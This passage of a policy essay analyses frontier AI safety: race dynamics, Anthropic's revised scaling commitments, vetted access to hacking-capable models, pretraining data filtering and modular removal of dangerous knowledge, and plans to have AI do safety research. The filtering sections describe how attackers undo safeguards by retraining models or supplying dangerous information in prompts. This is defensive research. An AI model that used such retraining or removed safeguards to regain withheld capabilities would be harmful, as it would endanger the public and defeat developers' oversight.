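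The game simplifies a model from *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so every precaution slows a team down. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

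Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it a chance of about *s* − *d* of winning without a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. It will therefore stay behind only if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

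*s* = *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4. If the lead also rises to 0.5, the leader can take every precaution. This supports Anthropic's commitment to delay while it has a clear lead, since that is when it gives up the least by being cautious.

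Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger usually rises with the number of teams, and that it rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A leader who doesn't know how close its rivals are may keep a larger safety margin than it needs to win. Publishing test results could therefore intensify a race, but governments and customers need those results to demand better safeguards.

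### When competition does not force safeguards down

A developer has little reason to cut a cheap safeguard, such as Anthropic's narrow filter against weapons questions. If removing it would gain a company 0.1 in revenue and save 0.1 in costs, a harm of just 0.3 to the company would be enough reason to keep it. Competition threatens expensive safeguards, such as long pauses and broad filters, far more. Anthropic's new policy fits this pattern, because it keeps the weapons filters unconditionally but makes most delays depend on what rivals do.

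Customers can also change the result. Suppose enough of them insist on safeguards so that a developer gains only 0.5 in revenue by cutting them. The total gain is then 1.5, which is less than the harm of 2. A government could do the same by fining developers more than 2 for cutting safeguards, if it could detect the cuts, or by requiring its approval before release.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two such proposals in the US Congress, neither of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

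Developers that interact repeatedly can also enforce safeguards on each other. Suppose each keeps its safeguards until the other cuts its own, then cuts them permanently. A developer that cuts first earns 6 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. It gains nothing by cutting if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. But this works only if the other developer notices the cut, and Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know how well its competitors protect their models.

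Karnofsky also doubts that the present situation fits this kind of game. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the example, suppose B believes that cutting safeguards does no harm. B then expects 5 if both companies cut them and 4 if both keep them, so it prefers a race. A promise from A to match B's caution would therefore achieve nothing, but a law that applied to both companies could still work.

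### The case against dropping the promise

The critics' complaint is partly about honesty. In comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others objected that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause was never a core goal and that he had always expected large revisions. He also wishes the original policy had not so strongly implied a unilateral commitment.

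Anthropic helped create that impression. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and described the pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The broader exception in the second version made the promise weaker than many people thought, but readers had good reason to take the original at face value.

Williams and Freund also worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. A pause would also have credibly signaled danger, whereas a Risk Report that admits to a high risk and then defends the release will attract much less attention. They still came to see the change more favorably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it was unlikely to keep.

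OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 weaken the competitive argument because they show that a company can stop some of its training for weeks and remain competitive. Anthropic's argument is much stronger when applied to the multi-year pause that Karnofsky feared, and Anthropic could have kept a promise of short pauses while dropping the rest.

The broadest attack on Anthropic came on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while it warns that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers cite the company's dropped pause commitments, its lobbying to weaken safety bills, and its promotion of self-improvement to investors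 as an advantage. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories.

Anthropic did weaken its pledge, as the statement says, but not "quietly", since it announced and explained the new version. The charge about lobbying has some support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought a bill drafted by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop. If competition prevents a company from being careful alone, the company should make strong regulation its first priority, as Williams and Freund also argue.

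Anthropic's chief executive has since moved closer to the critics' position. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, sets out principles for legislation and some voluntary steps. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

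Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the waiting period hopelessly inadequate. It probably slows progress less than OpenAI's first two-week pause, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models. It may be most valuable as a precedent that a law could extend to every developer.

### Giving defenders a head start

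The 2023 policy already allowed "tiered access", in which a few vetted users could work with capabilities too dangerous for general release. Its example was biology that could help both cancer researchers and weapon makers. Anthropic first applied the idea on a large scale in cybersecurity.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own products and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

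Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mozilla fixed 271 of the flaws the model found in its Firefox browser in a single release. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. In June, vetted users got access to Mythos 5, a stronger model.

The US government has also asked OpenAI to stage access to GPT-5.6 by limiting it to vetted partners. OpenAI's program for defenders, Daybreak, offers several levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, while verified defenders get fewer refusals in work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. A smaller group can use a more permissive model for authorized penetration testing.

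Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards for life scientists whose identity and work the company has checked.

The case for all these programs holds only if the head start lasts long enough to matter, defenders can use it, and vetting keeps attackers out.

### Does the head start last long enough?

The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws 60 days before attackers have a comparable model. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, they fix 750 in time. If fixing half takes them 180 days, they fix only about 206 in time.

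Fixing software flaws had become slower than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. Publishing a fix also puts users who haven't installed it at risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. An AI developer can give defenders more time by delaying its model's release, but helping overworked maintainers test and distribute patches may do more good.

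Defenders lose their head start when attackers get similar abilities without effective safeguards, whether from a rival, by theft, through a jailbreak or from an open model. One company therefore cannot decide how long the head start lasts. OpenAI already had Astra four months after the Glasswing announcement. It helped preserve the defenders' lead by limiting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a few testers, but a competitor that released everything at once could have ended that lead.

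### Can defenders use it?

Mozilla's results show that a capable organization can use early access to improve security within weeks. But Mozilla has engineers who know its code and can send updates to users automatically. A small hospital or water company may run old equipment that nobody updates, and have no one who can judge whether a reported flaw is real.

Small organizations benefit indirectly when Microsoft or Linux developers fix software that everyone uses. These fixes don't protect programs written just for them, or machines that no longer receive updates. Access to the model alone would not help these organizations much. They would need a service that finds, tests and installs fixes for them, and the large security companies in Glasswing could provide one if somebody paid for it.

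The argument for giving defenders early access is weaker in biology. A developer can fix a software flaw in days and send the fix to millions of computers, but a new vaccine requires trials, factories and people willing to take it. Giving biologists early access is still worthwhile for medicine, but it would rarely eliminate a biological threat before an attacker could use it.

### Does vetting keep attackers out?

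Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. If the checks reject 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones, the program admits one attacker and about 9,490 honest users. Vetting reduces the share of attackers from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

Whether the vetting is good enough depends on what an attacker could do with the model. If admitting one attacker is 5,000 times as bad as excluding an honest user, the program is worthwhile only with vetting. If it is 100,000 times as bad, as it might be for a biological weapon, the program should stay closed until the vetting improves. A company can also offer less dangerous help to the larger group and reserve the rest for a few users. Vetting does not stop attackers from stealing an honest user's account, so the company has to keep monitoring users after admitting them.

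Foreign users are harder for an American company to check, and the US government may not want them to have any access. The government's June order against foreign users led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 even for vetted defenders. Defenders abroad who rely on such a model could therefore lose it overnight through a decision their own government has no say in. Foreign users still benefit from fixes to widely used software, but the people who maintain a national tax system or a local bank's own code need access themselves to fix it.

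Makers of open models object to this arrangement. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French company Mistral describes the risk of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Open models let excluded defenders examine their own systems without asking permission, but they give attackers the same ability. Safety training offers little protection. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that further training costing less than 1% of the original training could almost certainly remove it.

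Access lists should grow as open models improve, because restricting a model no longer hinders attackers once they can find the same flaws with a freely available one.

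## Filtering training data to remove dangerous knowledge

Attackers can easily undo an open model's safety training because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. A developer could instead remove dangerous documents from the training data so that the model never learns what they contain.

Filtering also tests whether developers can control which capabilities a model has. People who say they can may mean that developers can keep a capability out of a model, block one it already has, or predict when one will appear. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, Anthropic's classifiers stop Fable 5 from hacking, but the same model can hack when Anthropic offers it as Mythos 5. The classifiers' success doesn't show whether Anthropic could have built the model without that skill.

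### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from unfiltered data, and others from data without documents related to biological threats. The filter had two stages:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to such threats. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage with more specialist text.
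2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and removed only those it judged to be about the threats.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, because the keyword check had already cleared over 90% of the documents.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, which was 9.4% of the documents in the final stage. In a weaker version, they used the classifier in that stage and removed only 5.0%, so the classifier would have kept nearly half of what the strict filter removed there.

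The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts close to those a weapon maker would need. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but still kept some knowledge.

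Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The tests covered 53 school and professional subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

### Resistance to further training

To simulate an attack, the researchers trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

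The attack was small in absolute terms, taking 17 hours on two chips and using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, because making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 and actually dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting data would stop many amateurs, but probably not a government with its own weapons scientists.

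The experiment also made filtering easier than it would be in practice. The keywords came from the same collection of documents that the researchers later used for the attack, whereas a real developer has to guess what an attacker will want to know.

A more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

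O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool adds little danger, because a person could use the same tool. This is reasonable for looking up one fact, but less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and work out how to combine them.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. Removing toxic text from the training data does not reliably make models harder to turn toxic, probably because being rude takes no special knowledge. Training the models on invented documents that taught false biology did not help either, and often raised their scores on the threat questions, perhaps because it familiarized them with the subject.

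### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, with a weaker result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data.

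Filtering the training data lowered the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since random guessing scores 25%, filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). If the model guessed at random on every question whose answer it had not learned, it had learned only about 12% of the answers without filtering and still learned about 8% with it.

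Tests of general knowledge, prose, code, and harmless chemistry and biology showed no significant loss of performance. Chen and colleagues could have removed more of the dangerous knowledge by lowering the classifier's threshold, but an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

A good score in testing did not guarantee a good filter. A classifier based on the larger model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at sorting artificial documents, but after adding it as a second check on real training data, the filter no longer reduced dangerous knowledge at all. The artificial documents were probably too unlike real ones.

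Companies say little about whether they filter the data for their best models. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" out of the training data for an open model. Stella Biderman, who worked on "Deep Ignorance", told Fortune that AI companies could easily afford such work but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

### Removable modules

Filtering gives a model one fixed set of knowledge, so a developer that wanted to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories but not to the public would have to train two models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method developed with the research company AE Studio that requires training only one.

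GRAM adds a separate group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. Suppose the general part of the model contributes 2 to an output that should be 5 for the virology text. Ordinary training would move the general part toward 5, but GRAM keeps it at 2 and trains the module to add the missing 3. Deleting the module returns the output to 2.

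The researchers made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module could be kept or deleted, so a single model had 16 possible configurations. They tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and the difference between having a module and not having it grew with model size. Knowledge removed by deleting a module was also about as hard to restore as knowledge filtered out of the training data.

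These results are encouraging, but the tests measured only how well the models predicted text. A model that is bad at predicting articles about hacking may still be able to hack. GRAM also works only if the dangerous skill ends up in the module. In the example, if general text had already brought the output to 5, the module would have had nothing to learn, and deleting it would not have changed the output. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

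The evidence that filtering can leave a model without a capability comes from small models and mostly concerns factual knowledge. The models in "Deep Ignorance", for example, were about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek's R1.

### Holding back hacking skills in Claude Opus

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a large commercial model, in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities during training. The announcement does not describe those efforts or report how well they worked. It also does not compare the model with a version trained without them, which would be needed to measure their effect.

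The published scores are consistent with some effect but do not establish one. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6. Other skills improved over the same period. The Decoder reports that accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. Any effect of Anthropic's efforts did not extend to every hacking skill, since Opus 4.7 made partial progress on attacks against the Firefox browser in 45.2% of attempts, about twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

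For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training on hacking tasks, according to the launch announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Their hacking skills improved anyway. These scores, from Anthropic's reports on the models, are without safeguards:

| Model | Attempts that produced a working Firefox attack | Average steps completed on ExploitBench, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 3.7 |
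| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 5.6 |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 10.1 |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 10.8 |

Anthropic attributes the improvement in Opus 5 to better general ability. That is plausible, because finding a security flaw is much like finding any other bug. In a test that involved finding new flaws in open-source software, Opus 5 succeeded on 79.4% of targets, almost the same rate as Mythos 5 and about twice that of Opus 4.8.

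Opus 5 is clearly worse than Mythos 5 at turning security flaws into attacks, even though the two score almost the same on Anthropic's index of general ability. Opus 5's lack of hacking practice in training may explain this gap, but so could other differences between the models. The UK AI Security Institute found the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks. Leaving out practice tasks may have held back one hacking skill, but did not keep Opus 5 from learning to hack. Filtering security documents out of the training data might have had a larger effect, but Anthropic did not say that it had done this.

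Blocking the ability worked much better, at least against undisguised requests. Safeguards cut Opus 4.8's success rate on CyberGym from 78.8% to 1.0%.

### The virus-shell test

Another skill that Anthropic did not train for is predicting whether an altered virus shell will assemble. Gene therapies use the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which do not cause disease, to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Altering the shell can improve a therapy but can also stop the shell from assembling. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants, and each AI model had to estimate the probability that each variant would assemble.

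In the hardest version, the model had ordinary scientific software but no internet access, no data on similar viruses and only one chance to submit its answers. The score was the chance that the model would rate a randomly chosen working variant above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models, which weren't explicitly trained for this task, beat protein language models, AI systems specialized in proteins. Opus 5 later did the same.

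The result is less dramatic than it sounds because the testers applied the specialized system, ESM-2, without adapting it to these viruses, and because assembly is the simplest property of the shell to predict. The models also had the identity of the virus and could use what they had learned from published research, so removing virology papers from their training data might have lowered their scores.

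Results on a second test from Dyno are harder to explain by remembered facts. Models received a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an undisclosed experiment. They had to predict the numbers for other sequences and design new sequences that would score as high as possible. On average, Opus 5 did better than three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken the test. The patterns were in the data supplied, so a model could find them with statistics and programming even if it had read little about RNA.

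### Why reasoning is harder to filter

A particular fact may appear in only a few training documents, so a filter that misses some of them may still keep the model from learning it. If a laboratory detail appears in 40 of a billion documents and the filter removes 95% of those 40, only two remain in the training data.

Suppose a model learns to predict how mutations change proteins by training on ten million documents about chemistry, statistics and programming, and 1% of these mention dangerous viruses. Filtering out every document that mentions them would still leave 9.9 million. To remove the skill, the developer would have to remove much of the material on chemistry, statistics and programming, which would make the model worse at everything else that depends on it.

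A model that reasons well can work around gaps in its knowledge by inferring a missing fact from related ones, looking it up, or learning it from data that a user provides. A filter is therefore likely to protect less as models improve, even if it removes the same documents. Filtering could still slow down an attacker who needs details that are hard to infer or find, such as unpublished laboratory techniques.

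### Predicting when a capability will arrive

A developer has to decide before training what to filter, so it needs to predict which capabilities will become dangerous. General progress is fairly predictable. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell on the trend line of Anthropic's index, which combines dozens of tests, though Mythos Preview and Opus 5 were above it.

Individual skills are harder to predict. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the CyberGym score rose from 74% to 83%, so anyone who had followed only that test would have expected a modest improvement. But the share of attempts that produced a working Firefox attack rose from 0.8% to 72%. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, confirms that Mythos Preview was a big jump in this kind of hacking, and notes that the jump was hard to see because models were already near the top score on many of the early tests.

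Even after a model is trained, test scores can be a poor guide to what it can do. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored about the same on Anthropic's automated biology tests. The company then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to measure the difference, but they suggest that models with similar test scores can differ greatly in practical work.

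Developers can predict roughly how capable their next model will be, but they can't reliably predict which dangerous skills it will have. They will miss some dangers if they filter only for the ones they already expect, but filtering out everything that might become dangerous will also remove a lot of useful science.

### What removal costs researchers

Much of the knowledge these filters target is useful in medicine. WMDP-Bio includes questions about which viruses best deliver genes into cells, which is basic knowledge for gene therapy researchers. A model that fails these questions may be safer, but it is also less useful to them.

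Like data filtering, a classifier restricts researchers, but its developer can adjust it. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier within two months. It also let all users of Opus 5 search source code for security flaws, but kept blocking searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. If a developer has removed a subject from the training data, restoring it requires more training and possibly a new model. The developer also can't unlock the subject for scientists whose identity it has verified, because the model never learned it.

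Filtering never interrupts a harmless request, and it requires no extra computation once the model is trained. However, a biologist may not realize that the model lacks a whole area of knowledge, and may mistake a poor answer for the best one available.

Researchers could recover some of what they lose. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and let a filtered model search it only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information it is given, a weakness in an open model, would then be useful. Alternatively, if GRAM works in large models, a company could leave the virology module in place for vetted laboratories.

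For a model that stays on the company's servers, classifiers with verified access usually seem better than filtering, because researchers who need the knowledge can still get it. Filtering makes more sense for open models, where anyone can remove the other safeguards. Even then, the developer should remove only specific facts that few legitimate users need. A broader filter would take more knowledge from researchers and still leave the model's general reasoning intact.

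## Plans to have AI do safety research first

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model works poorly for skills that depend on general reasoning. Several longer-range plans assume that AI will gain dangerous abilities and aim to have protections ready in time. In most of these plans, AI would do much of the protective work, so their success depends on AI capabilities being controllable and consistent.

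### Developing the protection first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Both kinds may still arrive. If a dangerous technology would appear in 2035 and the defense against it in 2038, delaying the danger by one year and bringing the defense forward by two would make both appear in 2036.

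Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) developed this into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development*. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as refusal training changes a model. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the risky technology, as a software patch limits what a hacking model can do. A substitute offers the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Funders would forecast which technologies raise risks, pay for the protective ones now and hold back the risky ones. The plan delays dangerous technologies but does not rely on later AI to solve anything.

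### Using AI to make AI safer

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes relying on AI for safety work. He describes one feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and another in which it speeds up safety work. This work includes making systems safe, measuring their risks and being able to hold back capabilities. The second loop has to keep up with the first or slow it down.

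Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is good enough to help greatly with safety but could not yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. He would use AI for safety work as soon as it is useful, and build the ability to slow down so that developers can stay in the sweet spot longer. During that period, AI would do much of the work of aligning far more capable systems.

Two papers from the research group Forethought divide the work differently. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up the development of particular AI applications, such as tools for forecasting, negotiating and verifying agreements, and automating safety research. They suggest that people can start now on the data, tests and software each tool needs, so that it is ready soon after general models are good enough, and can skip any work that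 later AI will do easily.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse focus more on problems that cannot wait for better AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Some decisions would then come before highly capable AI could help with them, or would permanently close off options. They would leave problems for better AI if delay would do little harm, but would start now on preventing extreme concentrations of power and on setting rules for space resources and digital minds. Such rules are easier to agree on while nobody knows who will benefit.

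OpenAI has the most concrete plan. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because it could also do safety and alignment research. People still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

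OpenAI admits that it does not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that safety may not keep pace. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules while the company described its progress in automating research.

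### The argument in four premises

Most of these plans share an argument for putting early AI to work on safety:

1. AI becomes able to help with safety before it becomes dangerous, or at the same time.
2. Developers can direct this ability to safety work.
3. AI does the work consistently enough for people to trust it.
4. Safeguards do not block the work itself.

The plans rely on these premises to different degrees, and some exist because a premise might fail:

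| Proposal | What it relies on | What it prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technology development | A version of premise 2: governments and funders can change the order in which technologies arrive | Dangerous technologies arriving first |
| Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* | All four | A sweet spot that is too short, by slowing capabilities |
| *AI Tools for Existential Security* | Premises 2 and 4, and premise 3 for each tool's own task | Helpful tools arriving late unless someone speeds them up |
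| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | None for the work it would do now, but 1 and 3 for what it postpones | Problems that arrive before AI can help |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | All four, especially premise 3 | Safety falling behind, in which case OpenAI says it would slow or stop |

### Will help arrive in time?

Premise 1 is doubtful for AI research because the skills that would help with safety also make AI more capable. METR studied this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before (summarized in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR thinks AI is probably the main reason progress is still this fast.

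METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. The redaction is a reasonable safeguard, but it prevents outsiders from checking a conclusion that plans like Carlsmith's depend on.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capabilities grow through more computing power and through better algorithms. If AI is speeding up only the algorithms, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding improvements takes both labor, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

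√(*L* × *C*).

With *C* unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra settles on a very uncertain figure of about ten, because ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

Safety research also needs experiments, so the same formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI would speed it up. With ten times the labor and no extra computing power, a safety team would work about 3.2 times as fast. Suppose the sweet spot would have lasted 12 months at the old pace. If capabilities advance twice as fast, it lasts only 6 months, but the team does about 19 months' worth of work in that time. If AI made the team only 1.5 times as fast, it would do 9 months' worth, less than the 12 it would have done without AI. Carlsmith's plan could therefore still work with a shorter sweet spot, provided AI speeds up safety research more than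 it speeds up capabilities.

### Can developers direct AI to safety work?

A developer can decide which projects its staff and models work on, even if it cannot control which skills a model has. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributes this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. The figure is a rough proxy for effort and does not measure how much useful research resulted.

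Computing power does not move to safety as easily. When OpenAI restricted the use of Astra in August, the computing power assigned to models of Astra's class for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers shifted most of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI does not say how much of the extra work concerned safety. But restricting a dangerous model evidently frees computing power for safety only if the company reserves it. Under the formula, a safety team with ten times the labor would work about 3.2 times as fast, or about 5.5 times as fast if it also had three times the computing power.

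### What a 50% success rate means

Premise 3 has the most evidence, and the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a large collection, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

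*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On most of METR's coding and optimization tasks, models match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

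A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. The model itself may take much less time. Anyone who wants to trust the results needs a higher success rate, which the model reaches only on much shorter tasks. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, 90% on tasks of 3 hours, and 99% on tasks of 16 minutes.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

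Increasing task length by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A planner who projects the trend forward assumes that difficulty will not flatten or steepen similarly at longer task lengths.

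### Uneven results in real research

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use the word "jagged" for models that match experts on hard tasks and fail at some that most people find easy. OpenAI's data show the same unevenness within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) tracks how coding agents do on tasks that researchers actually gave them. EconoTimes reports these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

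| Type of task | Period | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours for a person | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours for a person | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to October | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | August to October | 25% |

The improvement since March is large, although OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The differences between kinds of work matter more for premise 3. If a project needed one task of each of the last two kinds and the results were independent, it would succeed without help about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25), so good monitoring would do little to help it succeed.

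The figures also fall far short of what METR's horizons might suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. An extrapolation from METR's data and a general index of AI ability gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam puts this at 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which implies that the OpenAI estimate is about 12 minutes of human work.

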